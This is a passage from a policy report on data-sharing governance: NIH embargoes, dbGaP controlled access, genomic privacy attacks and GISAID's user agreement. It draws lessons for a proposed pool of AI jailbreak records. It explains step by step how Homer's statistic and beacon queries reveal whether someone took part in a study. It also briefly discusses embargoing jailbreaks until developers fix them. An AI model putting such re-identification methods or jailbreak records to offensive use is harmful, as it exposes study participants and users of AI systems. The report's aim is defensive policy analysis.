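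The NIH suspended the users in the first three incidents from its controlled-access data for six months and made them destroy what they had downloaded. After the last incident, it changed the default to 12 months. This small change probably prevented more breaches than any of the suspensions.

Five known incidents in eleven years is very few, but the figure is hard to interpret because many of the approved requests must have involved data with no embargo in force, and the list includes only incidents the NIH found out about. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* (Simpson, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2014) reports a 2010 survey of members of a society for genetic epidemiology, 45 of whom had contributed data to the NIH database. Two of the 45 wrote that another group had published findings from their data before the embargo ended. These cases may be on the NIH's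 list, or the agency may never have recorded them. The survey cannot show how common scooping is, because only 27 per cent of those surveyed responded and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer.

Outside the NIH system, editors had to work out what the etiquette required. In 2013 the journal *BMC Genomics* published a comparison of 103 fungal genomes. It then emerged that the authors had used some unpublished genomes without telling the laboratories that produced them. Nanda and Kowalczuk, who worked for the journal's publisher, report that the authors agreed to a correction removing nine genomes from the analysis, though only two of the nine were under embargo.

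They add that reviewers usually notice such problems, but that neither reviewers nor editors can be expected to know the conditions attached to every genome. Their publisher now tells authors to contact the owners of unpublished data before starting work, citing the Fort Lauderdale and Toronto agreements as the basis. The Fort Lauderdale text is milder, suggesting only that discussion with the producers might be best "in some cases". Over ten years, custom had turned this courtesy into something close to a requirement for permission, which the delegates in 2003 had tried to avoid.

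### Whether embargoes are worth the trouble

The main argument for an embargo is that some data would otherwise never reach the pool. Contreras told Washington University in St. Louis, "I think you must have a compromise," because otherwise nobody will create the shared collection. Project leaders have often agreed with him. *Controlling new knowledge* describes a nine-month embargo in ENCODE, NHGRI's project to catalogue the working parts of the human genome. *The European Reference Genome Atlas* (2024) describes the pilot phase of an effort to sequence Europe's species. Teams had to upload their data immediately to an internal repository, where every member could use them, but each team could keep its data out of the public archives until its first publication, for at most two years.

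It is less clear how many contributors an embargo wins over. In the survey by Simpson and colleagues, 25 of the 45 contributors thought the embargo too short for the analyses they wanted to do and only ten thought it long enough, but all 45 had contributed anyway. Another 26 respondents had decided against applying for NIH money because of the sharing policy. Their stated reasons were mostly that consent forms or national law ruled out sharing. Six did not trust the system, which might include fears about credit, but nobody listed the embargo itself. The survey supports Simpson and colleagues' call for longer embargoes as a matter of fairness, but it is poor evidence that longer embargoes would bring in more data.

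*Troubleshooting Public Data Archiving* gives a rough measure of demand for embargoes in ecology and evolution, where authors usually archive data when their article appears. One archive let them withhold the data for another year without giving a reason, and 7.4 per cent did so. These authors had already published once, so they had less to lose than a genome centre. Still, the option did little to delay releases, since more than nine in ten authors didn't use it.

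*Is the NIH policy for sharing GWAS data running the risk of being counterproductive?* (2010) describes researchers who have a better claim to protection because they never agreed to build a public resource. They began their studies without NIH money and came under its policy only because they later collaborated with someone who had an NIH grant. A company would be in much the same position if its safety records ended up in a shared pool because a customer or partner had to report.

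One argument against embargoes is that they delay the spread of findings. A user who finds something important in month two cannot tell other scientists until the embargo ends. The early release of human sequence showed how much can be learned in such a period, as scientists used it to publish new information on 30 disease genes before the draft genome appeared. *Toward unrestricted use of public genomic data* (2019) argues that anyone should be able to use publicly funded data as soon as they are available, whether or not the producers have published.

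The NIH said it dropped its embargo in 2014 because users found the dates hard to track, especially when one dataset had several embargoes for different types of data, and it worried that they would break the rules by accident. Some commenters warned that data would come out more slowly without an embargo, and under the NIH's own timetable it did. The agency accepted later access in exchange for a rule that users could hardly break, because they could not publish data they had not yet received.

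That choice was easier for the NIH than it would be for a voluntary pool, because the NIH could make its grantees share and so did not need to offer them much. A voluntary pool has to give contributors some reason to take part, and a short embargo with a single expiry date is fairly easy to offer.

### Credit embargoes and repair embargoes

All these embargoes protect the credit of those who release data early. AI developers who ask outsiders to keep quiet about a newly found jailbreak usually want time to fix it, and rules designed for one purpose work poorly for the other.

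An embargo that restricts only publication protects credit, because a scientist gains little from a discovery that nobody hears about. It does not stop an attacker, who can use a jailbreak without publishing anything. To allow time for a repair, the steward has to increase knowledge latency for the public while giving the developer the details at once. A credit embargo can expire on a fixed date, but a repair embargo should last until the developer has fixed the flaw, with an outer limit so that a slow developer cannot prolong it indefinitely. If someone breaks a credit embargo, a journal can retract the paper and the producers recover part of what they lost, but nobody can withdraw a working jailbreak once it is public.

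A researcher who waits for a repair may also lose credit for finding the flaw if someone else discovers it and publishes first. A pool could protect that credit with a version of the marker paper, a dated notice that names the finder and the general type of flaw. It could withhold the details of the attack until the developer has fixed the problem.

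## The NIH genotype database: controlled access after a privacy attack

Embargoes protect the laboratory that produced the data, but the people whose DNA it read could lose their privacy even if every scientist waited to publish. The NIH created dbGaP, its Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes, in 2006 partly to protect these people. A genotype is the set of genetic variants a person carries, and a phenotype is anything observable about that person, such as height, blood pressure or a diagnosis. Researchers need both to work out which variants accompany which diseases.

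Deleting names from genotype records does not make them anonymous. *Open Access Data Sharing in Genomic Research* cites a 2004 finding that as few as 30 to 80 variants can single out one person, and a genome-wide study may record several hundred thousand for each participant. The database therefore had two tiers. Individual records, with codes in place of names, were under controlled access. Only approved applicants could obtain them, for a stated purpose and under binding terms. Anyone could download study descriptions and summary statistics.

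Summary statistics describe a whole group. They might show that a certain variant makes up 31 per cent of the copies in patients and 28 per cent in healthy volunteers. Geneticists assumed that nobody could identify individuals from such averages, much as a town's average income does not reveal who lives there.

### How an average can give someone away

Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) proved this assumption wrong in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, a paper on how to tell whether a particular person's DNA is present in a forensic sample that mixes DNA from many people. A study's summary statistics pose the same problem because, like a mixed sample, they give only the overall frequency of each variant.

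The method compares three numbers for each variant:

- Y is the variant's frequency in the person's own genome. It is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the person has no copies, one or two.
- M is its frequency in the mixture, or among the study's participants.
- Pop is its frequency in a reference population of similar ancestry.

From these the method calculates how much closer the person is to the study than to the reference population:

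D = |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|

Each participant pulls a study's averages slightly towards their own genotype. Suppose a study has 100 participants and a variant has a frequency of 0.5 in the reference population, so Pop is 0.5. The person of interest has two copies of the variant, so Y is 1. If the other 99 participants match the reference population exactly, this person's presence raises M to 0.505. D is then 0.5 − 0.495, or 0.005.

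That figure is worthless by itself, because chance alone would typically move the frequency in a group of 100 people by about 0.035. Over many variants, however, the accidents tend to cancel out while the person's small pull keeps adding up. The test statistic measures this:

T = mean(D) / (sd(D) / √s)

Here s is the number of variants, and sd(D) is the standard deviation of D, which measures how much D varies across variants. If the person is not in the study, T should be close to zero.

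In an illustrative case, the mean of D is 0.002, its standard deviation is 0.1 and the attacker has 500,000 variants. The square root of 500,000 is about 707, so the denominator is about 0.00014 and T is about 14. Statisticians usually start to treat a result as evidence when T is about 2. With the same mean and standard deviation, 50,000 variants would give a T of 4.5, and 500 variants would give 0.45, which is no evidence. The calculation somewhat overstates the attacker's certainty because it treats the variants as independent, although people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together.

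Homer and colleagues tested the method on real mixtures of DNA from people whose genotypes they already knew. In the mixtures of more than 40 people, they identified everyone who was present and nobody who was absent, even when the person they were testing for had supplied only about 0.1 per cent of the DNA. The test distinguished those present from those absent as well with 50,000 variants as with 500,000. Their simulations extended the result to groups of 1,000. In mixtures of only two people, the test also picked out contributors' relatives, so an attacker could use a parent's genotype to find a son or daughter.

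An attacker must already have the genotype of the target or a close relative at tens of thousands of variants, the study's frequencies for those variants, and a reference population with matching ancestry. If the reference population's ancestry doesn't match, someone may resemble the study's participants merely because their families come from the same part of the world.

The attacker learns only that the target took part in the study. But studies often give separate frequencies for patients, and identifying someone in that group reveals their diagnosis. The target's genome could already have shown the attacker a raised risk of schizophrenia, for example, but not that the target had the illness.

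### Ten years of closed summaries

The NIH responded in 2008 by moving summary statistics into controlled access while it assessed the science and the risks. This was sensible, since the agency could reopen the files later. NIH slides on the policy list aggregate data in the same tier as individual genotypes and show only study protocols and descriptions as open.

Restricting access hurt legitimate users. According to NHGRI's *GSR update FAQs*, scientists use summary results to check the findings of other studies and to see how common a variant is in different populations. Summary results can also help to interpret a patient's genetic test, because a variant found in many healthy people is unlikely to cause a rare disease.

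On 1 November 2018, after a public consultation in 2017, the NIH announced that it would restore open access to the summary results of most studies. NIH's *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (2018) points out that journals had kept publishing summary results because readers need them to judge a study's conclusions. NHGRI's *Access to Genomic Summary Results* adds that other groups had meanwhile developed heavily used resources. NIH's *Responsible Use of Human Genomic Data Informational Resource* considers the risk low for most studies. The submitting institution can still request controlled access if a study raises particular concerns about privacy or harm to a group.

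The argument about journals is weaker than it sounds, because a paper usually prints results for only a few variants and Homer's test needs thousands. A better reason for reopening the files is that an attacker must already have the target's genome and, for most studies, would learn little that could hurt anyone. That was also true in 2008, but by 2018 the agency had changed its view of whether the risk justified restricting access. It took ten years to revise a measure it had introduced as provisional. A steward that closes data in an emergency should probably set a date for reviewing the decision. AI evaluators who publish a benchmark's overall score but withhold the breakdown will have to make a similar judgement about whether the risk justifies the restriction.

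### A thousand yes-or-no questions

Some geneticists hoped to avoid the problem by releasing even less. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), an international group that develops standards for sharing genomic data, launched a network of search services known as beacons. A beacon tells users only whether anyone in its database has a particular variant, without releasing frequencies or records. *Aftermath of bustamante attack on genomic beacon service* reports that 23 organisations belonged to the network.

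In *Privacy Risks from Genomic Data-Sharing Beacons*, Shringarpure and Bustamante (2015) needed only 1,000 yes-or-no questions to detect a genome in a working beacon. The genome came from the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers make their DNA public. The attacker asks about variants the target is known to carry. If the target is in the database, every answer should be yes, apart from occasional data errors; otherwise, some of the rarer variants should produce a no. A long run of yeses is therefore strong evidence that the target is in the database. If the beacon covers patients with one disease, the attacker also learns the target's diagnosis.

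Shringarpure and Bustamante suggested ending anonymous queries and setting a minimum size for beacons. A larger beacon helps because someone else in it is more likely to carry the same rare variant. Operators could also obscure answers about rare variants or limit how many questions each user may ask about any one genome.

GA4GH welcomed the analysis but stressed that the attack worked only if the attacker already had the genome of the target or of a very close relative, which it called a "currently exceptional scenario". That scenario becomes less exceptional as more people have their DNA tested. A more recent paper, *Beacon Reconstruction Attack*, describes a method for reconstructing the genomes in a beacon with the help of summary statistics. An attacker who could do that reliably would not need the genome in advance. This method also suggests that a steward should assess releases together,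 because two sources that are fairly safe separately may be less safe when combined.

### One application from start to finish

A cardiologist who wants individual records from a heart study in dbGaP chooses the datasets and describes in writing the research they will be used for. Each dataset has limits based on what its participants agreed to. Some allow general research, some only research on a named disease, and some only non-profit work. If the participants in the heart study agreed only to heart disease research, the cardiologist cannot use their records to study depression.

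The university has to approve the request before the NIH considers it. According to NCBI's *Starting Point to Applying for dbGaP Data*, the application goes first to the university's signing official, who can legally bind the university. It must also name a senior information technology official who can vouch for the computers that will hold the data. These requirements make the university answerable for what its staff do, and let the NIH deal with an institution rather than one scientist.

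The application then goes to the dataset's data access committee, which decides who may have the data. NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP* says the committee may approve a request, reject it or return it for revision. The committee checks the proposed research against the limits on how the data may be used, and may ask for more information if the purpose is unclear or the work might harm a group of people, for example by stigmatising them.

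Once the committee agrees, the cardiologist can download the files and share them with the staff and trainees named or supervised under the application. They must follow the same terms, and nobody may pass the data to outsiders. The university must report any violation of the terms to the committee within 24 hours of discovering it. If the cardiologist moves to another university, the project must close and the new employer must support a new application.

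Approval lasts for a fixed period. The NIH describes what happens after approval in most detail in its terms for developers, who build software and other infrastructure that uses the data. Under NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026), approved developers have access for two years. To renew it, they must describe what they did with the data, report any misuse and explain why they need more time. When they finish, they must destroy every copy of the data and anything they derived from it.

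Sanctions in dbGaP have usually been suspensions of one to six months, often with an order to destroy the data. The 2026 developer terms go further. After reporting an incident, a developer has three business days to submit a detailed written account of what happened and how to prevent a recurrence. The NIH can suspend or revoke access immediately, revoke it without cause, and ask a court for an injunction.

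Much of the data comes with a Certificate of Confidentiality, which generally forbids anyone holding the records from disclosing a participant's identifiable information in legal proceedings without the participant's consent. The certificate protects the people in a study, not the institution that ran it. A similar certificate for AI incident reports would therefore protect the users who appear in them, but it would not protect the developer from lawsuits.

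### Approvals, delays and violations

Committees approve most requests. An early committee, which handled requests for data from six genome-wide studies, approved 749 of the 945 (79 per cent) it received between 2007 and 2011. Its median time from receipt to approval fell from 14 days to eight over that period. For the database as a whole, the NIH slides list 20,272 approvals out of 30,374 requests, about two thirds. The remainder may include requests sent back for revision as well as refusals.

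Waiting times have depended heavily on the committee. One user wrote in a public comment published by the NIH that several committees took one to three business days, while the National Cancer Institute's took about two months, although its charter committed it to a review within 21 business days. Renewals took just as long, so a scientist could lose time in the middle of an approved project.

NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* puts the 38 violations recorded up to July 2018 at 0.1 per cent of approved requests. Five of these concerned embargoes. The NIH case list suggests where the other 33 began:

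| Where the problem arose | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Users and their institutions | 14 | A user put data on a file-sharing site, where three outsiders downloaded them |
| NIH software, staff or committees | 12 | A software bug recorded a committee's refusal as an approval |
| Submission of data | 7 | An investigator submitted records of 77 people who had not agreed to broad sharing |

The most common offence by users was doing research that their applications had not described. The seven cases led to suspensions of three to six months. Some of these users may have followed an interesting result further than they should have. One noticed the mistake and reported it, but received the same three-month suspension as others who had not reported theirs. A steward that depends on people to report their own errors might want to penalize them less when they do.

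The agency made nearly as many mistakes as the users did. Twice it swapped the labels on two datasets, so that the one reserved for non-profit research appeared to be open to all researchers. In the case of the 77 people, 64 users had already downloaded the records and had to destroy them along with their analyses. The NIH says they all confirmed doing so, but confirmation is a weaker safeguard than never releasing the data.

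No entry on the list describes an attempt to identify a participant. This is encouraging, but anyone who made such an attempt would probably not have reported it. GAO's *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that the NIH learned of violations from researchers' progress updates and admissions, and from whistleblowers. The NIH did not proactively check whether researchers followed specific security rules, such as encrypting the data.

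GAO counted 40 violations between July 2018 and March 2024, seven of which involved compromised servers, according to the technology news site The Stack. The earlier list contains one report of a vulnerable security system, which the university repaired before anyone broke in. We cannot tell whether the rate of violations rose without knowing how many requests the NIH approved after 2018. But the server breaches are a more serious kind of failure, because data can be stolen even when the applicants and the committee do everything right.

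### Security rules and closed borders

In September 2025, NIH addressed some of these weaknesses with common standards for its controlled-access repositories (NIH, 2025). The standards cover how repositories process applications, what security repositories and their users need, and what repositories must tell the public. The last of the requirements took effect on 25 February 2026. According to GAO, repositories must now verify the identity of researchers and institutions, log their activity and audit it. In response, GAO closed its recommendation on monitoring. The logs should make incidents easier to trace, but they will presumably be less useful for finding out what someone does with a copy of the data on a university's own computers.

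The agency also began to exclude applicants by country. Since 4 April 2025, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) has barred institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from the agency's controlled data. The ban also applied to work already under way. In Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*, a spokesperson said the NIH was ending any remaining projects in those countries. The affected repositories hold data on cancer, Alzheimer's disease, adolescent brain development and other topics.

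Supporters of the ban can point to warnings from American intelligence agencies, summarised by GAO. These agencies fear that a foreign government could use genomic data to build profiles of Americans for surveillance or coercion, and consider China willing and able to collect such data. An institution's signed agreement is also less reliable if its government can compel it to hand over the files. But the rule treats a cancer researcher in Shanghai with a spotless record the same as an intelligence officer, and it would not stop a spy who works at a university in a country the ban doesn't cover.

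In December 2025 the NIH proposed extending controlled access well beyond dbGaP. The draft would cover several kinds of human data, including genomic data, personal health data and facial images, according to a summary by the CITI Program, which provides research ethics training. Researchers could share these data openly only if participants' consent allowed it and the institution judged the risk very low, or if the law required it. A repository that only asked users to register would no longer count as controlled. Under the proposal published in the Federal Register (2025), institutions would not have to withdraw data they had already shared, but the NIH would expect them to assess the risk.

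The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) replied that the policy should allow responsible international collaboration. It also asked the NIH to clarify how the policy applied to enclaves and to federated analysis, in which researchers send their calculations to the data and receive only the results. The request was reasonable because such systems can reduce the need to hand out copies.

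### When a trained model counts as data

A generative AI model learns from examples and produces new text, images or sequences. It can also memorise and reproduce some of those examples, so a model trained on controlled genomes might reveal part of somebody's genome to a person who never applied for access.

The NIH notice *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, issued on 28 March 2025, deals with this by treating the model and its parameters, the numbers it learns in training, as forms of the data, called "Data Derivatives". Scientists may still train generative models on controlled data if the NIH has approved that use. They may share a model only with collaborators who are also approved users, and must delete it when the project closes, though they can apply to renew the project to keep using the model. They may not paste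 controlled data into a public AI tool, since that would pass the data to the company that runs it.

The rule applies equally to a model that has memorised nothing and one that can reproduce a participant's genome, and other scientists cannot check a published model without obtaining approval themselves. But it is simple to apply, whereas a rule based on how much a model leaks would need a reliable test for leakage. The NIH presented the rule as temporary until it could issue fuller guidance. In May 2025, the agency used its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* to ask for ways to reduce leakage that would still let people develop and adopt such tools.

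The same rule would cause more trouble in a pool of jailbreaks. One of the best uses of such a pool is to train models to recognise and refuse attacks, and developers would want to put those models into public products. If only approved users could use models trained on the pool, the records could do little to protect anyone else. The steward would have to distinguish models that can detect attacks from models that can write them.

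### Complaints about the committees

Users complain most often about delay, and the user who waited two months suggested temporary access until a committee could review the request. This would help honest applicants, but the NIH would be releasing data before anyone had checked whether the participants' consent allowed the research. Temporary access makes more sense for renewals, because a committee has already approved the project. The Federal Register (2026) also puts the application paperwork at 9,784 hours a year, which does not seem excessive for a system that handles thousands of requests in that time.

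Separate committees can also treat requests inconsistently. A scientist who needs several datasets may have to get approval from several committees, each working at its own speed. The common procedures of 2025 should reduce the differences, but they cannot ensure that two committees will interpret the same proposal the same way.

The NIH's All of Us programme, which aims to collect health and genetic data from at least a million Americans, avoids much of this by approving people instead of individual requests. As the National Academies describe it, a researcher's institution signs an agreement accepting responsibility, and the researcher takes a course, passes an examination and accepts a code of conduct. By December 2024, 1,038 institutions had signed. Approved researchers can start a new study without asking a committee, but must post a public description of it. They analyse the data in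 an online workspace and cannot take out individual records or models trained there.

This is faster, and the programme always keeps possession of the data. However, it does not check each project in advance, and relies on readers of the public descriptions to notice bad ones.

Access is unequal even without the ban on certain countries. A large university has an office that handles these applications, while an independent researcher may have no signing official or information technology director to name. Under the developer terms, students, trainees and postdoctoral fellows can work on a project but cannot lead one. The usual defence is that the NIH needs an institution it can hold responsible. That is persuasive for individual medical records but much less so for summary statistics, which is another reason to share harmless material without controlled access.

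Some critics think the committees grant access too readily. *Navigating data sharing in research* (Lewis, Clayton and colleagues, 2026) cites users who allegedly gained improper access to data from a federally funded study of adolescent brain development and misused them for research on race. A committee typically asks whether the applicant is a genuine researcher and whether the project fits the participants' consent. An applicant can satisfy both tests and still do work the participants would find abhorrent, particularly if the application describes it dishonestly.

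Consent can also become outdated. After the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, a record of a terminated pregnancy could put a participant at legal risk that she had no reason to consider when she joined a study. Lewis and colleagues' research network responded by leaving codes for elective abortion and gender-affirming care out of the medical records it extracted. This protects participants from anyone who obtains the data, with or without approval, but makes the data less useful for studying those patients' health.

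## GISAID: virus sequences shared under a user agreement

The NIH's committees protect people whose DNA is on file. A virus needs no privacy protection, but the country that finds it may still have reasons to withhold its data. At the end of 2006, Indonesia, which had suffered badly from avian influenza, stopped sending H5N1 virus samples to the World Health Organization (WHO).

For half a century, laboratories working with the WHO had analysed new influenza viruses every year, most of them from Asia. According to *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, Indonesia reportedly acted because an Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had given the WHO. The WHO also acknowledged that applicants had sought patents on modified versions of shared samples without the consent of the countries that supplied them. As Indonesia saw it, poor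 countries gave their viruses away, and companies in rich countries turned them into patented products that the poor countries could not afford.

*Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, written during the dispute, calls the refusal potentially dangerous for public health everywhere. Indonesia resumed some sharing in September 2007, but the disagreement over access to vaccines continued. Indonesia's position became known as viral sovereignty, the idea that a state has rights over the viruses found on its territory and may set terms for access to them. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* identifies this as the first time anyone explicitly invoked the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty, over access to human pathogens.

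### Why open databases did not help

Indonesia withheld physical samples, but sequences raised the same problem because companies can also use them to develop vaccines. GenBank and its partner databases in Europe and Japan let anyone use their data for any purpose, including a commercial one, which is why most scientists like them. For a government with Indonesia's complaint, these databases made matters worse, because a company could download a sequence anonymously without having to compensate or even credit the country that supplied it.

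Governments were also cautious because they feared economic damage and being known as the country that "caused" a pandemic, according to *Data, disease and diplomacy*, a study of how virus sharing developed. *Towards a post-pandemic future for global pathogen genome sequencing* points out that unrestricted databases work well in an outbreak only if the people who hold the data are comfortable uploading them.

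GISAID, the Global Initiative on Sharing All Influenza Data, offered a compromise. It grew out of a letter that more than 70 people signed in 2006. Shu and McCauley (2017), in *GISAID*, describe it as an alternative to the conventional public archives. Peter Bogner, a former studio executive at Time Warner, led the negotiations over its terms. GISAID's *Database Access Agreement* says the negotiations took 18 months, ended in May 2008, and involved health authorities, influenza researchers and companies that develop medical products.

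### The bargain, clause by clause

Users must identify themselves to receive personal credentials, and GISAID may show their names and employers to other users. They do not have to submit a research proposal, and unlike at the NIH, no committee reviews each project. Identification is meant to let contributors know who is using the data, and a company cannot take a sequence without leaving a record.

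Anyone who publishes results must acknowledge both the laboratory that obtained the specimen and the one that sequenced it, if they are different. This rule matters to a hospital in a poor country that sends its samples abroad for sequencing, because a paper might otherwise credit only the foreign laboratory. Under the influenza agreement (GISAID, 2011), being acknowledged does not mean a laboratory has given up any ownership rights it may have.

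Users must also "make best efforts to collaborate" with the laboratory that obtained the specimen and involve it in their research. This is the vaguest of the main clauses, because the agreement does not define a sufficient effort or specify whether a user may go ahead if the laboratory refuses. Contacting the laboratory is easy in a study of a single unusual virus, but a user comparing 5,000 sequences from 60 countries cannot realistically invite every laboratory to take part.

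Finally, users may not pass the data to anyone who has not signed the agreement, or put them in another influenza database without permission. This rule keeps the other promises enforceable, because someone who received a copy secondhand would not have agreed to acknowledge anybody. It also makes research harder to check, because scientists cannot publish the sequences alongside a paper and readers have to register to download them.

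In return, contributors may not attach conditions of their own, and all their data are available to every authorised user, including competitors. They may withhold their data from people outside GISAID, but they must tell those people that they can get the data by joining, and may not stop them from doing so.

Contributors acknowledge that other users may develop vaccines and treatments from their data, and the agreement does not require those users to share the products or the profits. GISAID met the demand for recognition but did not resolve Indonesia's main complaint.

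GISAID also gave itself the power to suspend access without notice, terminate a user's agreement for any reason or none with 30 days' warning, and change the terms by posting new ones on its website. A breach ends a user's rights automatically. Users who want to challenge GISAID must go to arbitration in Germany, which few university laboratories could easily afford.

### What it achieved in the pandemic

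In March 2013, China published sequences of a new avian influenza, H7N9, in GISAID on the same day that it told the WHO about three human infections. UCSC Genomics Institute's *Scientists call for fully open sharing of coronavirus genome data* cites this as an example of rapid sharing, and adds that Indonesia and other wary countries also began sharing through GISAID. In the same article, Marie-Paule Kieny, a French vaccine researcher, defends the system, arguing that sharing involves "sovereignty and equity" as well as science.

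The COVID-19 pandemic made GISAID far larger than the open databases. *Determining Gaps in Publicly Shared SARS-CoV-2 Genomic Surveillance Data* (Ohlsen, Hawksworth and colleagues, 2022) reports that on 21 March 2022 GISAID had 9.4 million coronavirus sequences from 209 countries and territories, while the open database GenBank had 4.0 million from 111 countries. *Trends and impacts of SARS-CoV-2 genome sharing* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that laboratories in 222 countries and regions had deposited 16.0 million in GISAID by the end of 2023, and that GenBank had over 8 million.

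Some of this lead is probably habit. Influenza laboratories already used GISAID, and once it held most of the world's data, new laboratories had good reason to use it too. But GISAID (2026) reports that the average country shares 90 per cent of its coronavirus sequences only through GISAID. Laboratories could usually upload a second copy to an open database, and most evidently choose not to. Some may want to avoid the extra work, so the figure does not prove that they object to open release, but the difference between 209 countries and 111 is hard to explain by convenience alone.

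There is less evidence that GISAID made sharing fast. *Geographical and temporal distribution of SARS-CoV-2 clades in the WHO European Region* reports a median of 40 days between taking a sample and publishing its sequence in GISAID in the first half of 2020. Laboratories published only 8 per cent of sequences within two weeks. Average delays were longer than the median because some uploads came very late. *Evaluating Data Sharing of SARS-CoV-2 Genomes for Molecular Epidemiology* reports average delays of more than 100 days on every continent in the first year of the pandemic.

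Ohlsen and colleagues combined GISAID and GenBank and found that the median delay fell with each major variant:

| First global wave | Median days from sample to submission |
|---|---|
| Alpha, winter 2020–21 | 39 |
| Delta, summer 2021 | 23 |
| Omicron, winter 2021–22 | 17 |

The Omicron figure makes sharing look somewhat faster than it was, because the slowest laboratories had not yet submitted their sequences when the count ended in March 2022. Delays were also much longer in poorer countries, with a 2021 median of 98 days for low-income countries and 20 for high-income ones. By 26 November 2021, when the WHO declared Omicron a variant of concern, laboratories had submitted only 76 of the 1,365 Omicron sequences they eventually shared from samples taken before that date.

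These delays are not comparable with the 24 hours of the Bermuda Principles, which ran from the moment a computer assembled a sequence. The pandemic figures start when someone takes a swab, so they include transport and laboratory work, and nobody can tell from them how long a finished sequence went unshared. They also count GISAID and GenBank together, so they cannot show whether GISAID was faster. GISAID's advantage was the number of countries that took part.

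### Complaints about access and leadership

In *Coronavirus sequence trove sparks frustration* (Science, 2021), a dozen scientists who relied on GISAID complained of an opaque process for getting access and unexplained interruptions afterwards. They also described angry telephone calls and threatening legal letters to people who fell foul of the rule against redistribution. Many blamed a secretive culture under Bogner.

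The most serious dispute over access began in March 2023, after an international group of scientists published an analysis of Chinese data it had found from the Wuhan market associated with early COVID-19 cases. The researchers at China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) who produced the data had their own paper under review at *Nature*. GISAID accused the group of knowingly breaking its terms, and The Hindu reported that some of the group's members could then no longer log in.

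GISAID told Science Chronicle (2025) that it had opened an inquiry after the Chinese researchers complained about two of the group's authors. GISAID temporarily lifted the ban. Meanwhile, the raw data had disappeared from view, and GISAID's spokesperson said only the scientists who generated them could decide whether to make them available. GISAID's *Data availability, 21 March 2023* (2023) explains that records become temporarily invisible while contributors update them.

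The dispute was about the collaboration clause. In an email to a researcher that month, GISAID (2023) argued that publishing an analysis before the data's producers had published theirs would be "scooping" and would break the duty to make best efforts to collaborate. But the agreement expressly allows users to publish results if they acknowledge the source, and it contains no embargo. GISAID treated a duty to try to collaborate as something close to a veto over publication. It had a reason, since contributors who expect to be scooped may stop contributing. These data concerned the origin of a pandemic, though, and a delay would have harmed the public much more than it would in an ordinary race between laboratories.

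A month later, *Science* published an investigation of GISAID's leadership, which Awesome Capital's *Control issues* (2023) reproduces. It describes how Jeremy Kamil, a virologist in Louisiana, became friendly with a Steven Meyers at GISAID, sometimes talking with him on the phone for hours. Meyers had a GISAID email address and, like Bogner, was born in Germany, lived in Santa Monica and had worked at Time Warner. The investigation questioned whether Meyers was a real person separate from Bogner. That doubt is a serious problem for GISAID because it requires its users to identify themselves. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law, called GISAID's conduct "secretive and punitive" in a comment republished by the O'Neill Institute (2023), and predicted that it would erode trust.

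### The data feeds

Ordinary users download sequences by hand. During the pandemic, GISAID also gave a few groups a data feed, a regularly updated file that their software could process automatically. One of these groups, Nextstrain, draws family trees of viruses to show how they spread and change. Public health agencies used such tools to spot new variants.

On 1 October 2025, GISAID stopped updating the file it had supplied to Nextstrain since early 2020. Bedford and Neher, who lead Nextstrain, write in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses* (2025) that GISAID did this with immediate effect, explaining that its "resources are limited" and that too few people were downloading the regional data packages Nextstrain prepared for GISAID's site. They reply that the packages were a by-product, created in May 2020 only because GISAID's rules prevented them from sharing the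 data behind their trees, and that the trees still had many visitors every day.

GISAID offered to run Nextstrain's software and hand over the results. Nextstrain objected because it continually changes its methods and wanted to keep its own analyses clearly separate from other people's. It remained open to publishing GISAID's trees under GISAID's name. The two sides disagree about what happened next. GISAID's *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) says GISAID was ready to support all 56 trees Nextstrain wanted, but the developer never followed up. In their February *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* (2026), Bedford and Neher accused GISAID of rewriting history and put their GISAID-based analyses on hold indefinitely.

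The January statement also gives GISAID's reasons for ending three other feeds:

- An evolutionary biologist had shared personal credentials with people who had not accepted the terms.
- Outbreak.info, a site that tracked variants, had gone 37 days without an update while still downloading the data. GISAID's Compliance Board rejected an appeal.
- CoV-Spectrum, a Swiss dashboard, had promised to show only aggregate data but let anonymous visitors extract the details of more than 17 million viruses.

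GISAID stresses that all four developers kept their ordinary access and that it must treat users equally. It has a reasonable case against CoV-Spectrum, if its account is accurate. In a letter to the developer, GISAID (2026) says a publicly available key let anyone retrieve the equivalent of a bulk download, which would have broken the promise that persuaded many contributors to share. The case against Outbreak.info is weaker, because an out-of-date website does not harm contributors much. GISAID does not allege any breach by Nextstrain, yet it listed that case alongside the others in a statement about misuse.

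The losses affected not only the four developers but also other scientists who used Nextstrain, CoV-Spectrum and Outbreak.info to look for new variants. Nextstrain still publishes weekly analyses from open data, but they cover less of the world because many countries submit mainly to GISAID. Ordinary access is a poor substitute because, as *Nextstrain automates real-time phylogenetic analysis of open data* notes, a password-protected database or manual downloads require someone to intervene every time an analysis is updated.

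User terms can therefore attract contributors who would be put off by open release, and a pool of AI safety records could use them to draw in companies outside members-only exchanges such as the Frontier Model Forum's. But everyone would then depend on the steward, so it should have to give notice and reasons before ending anyone's access, and someone independent should hear appeals.

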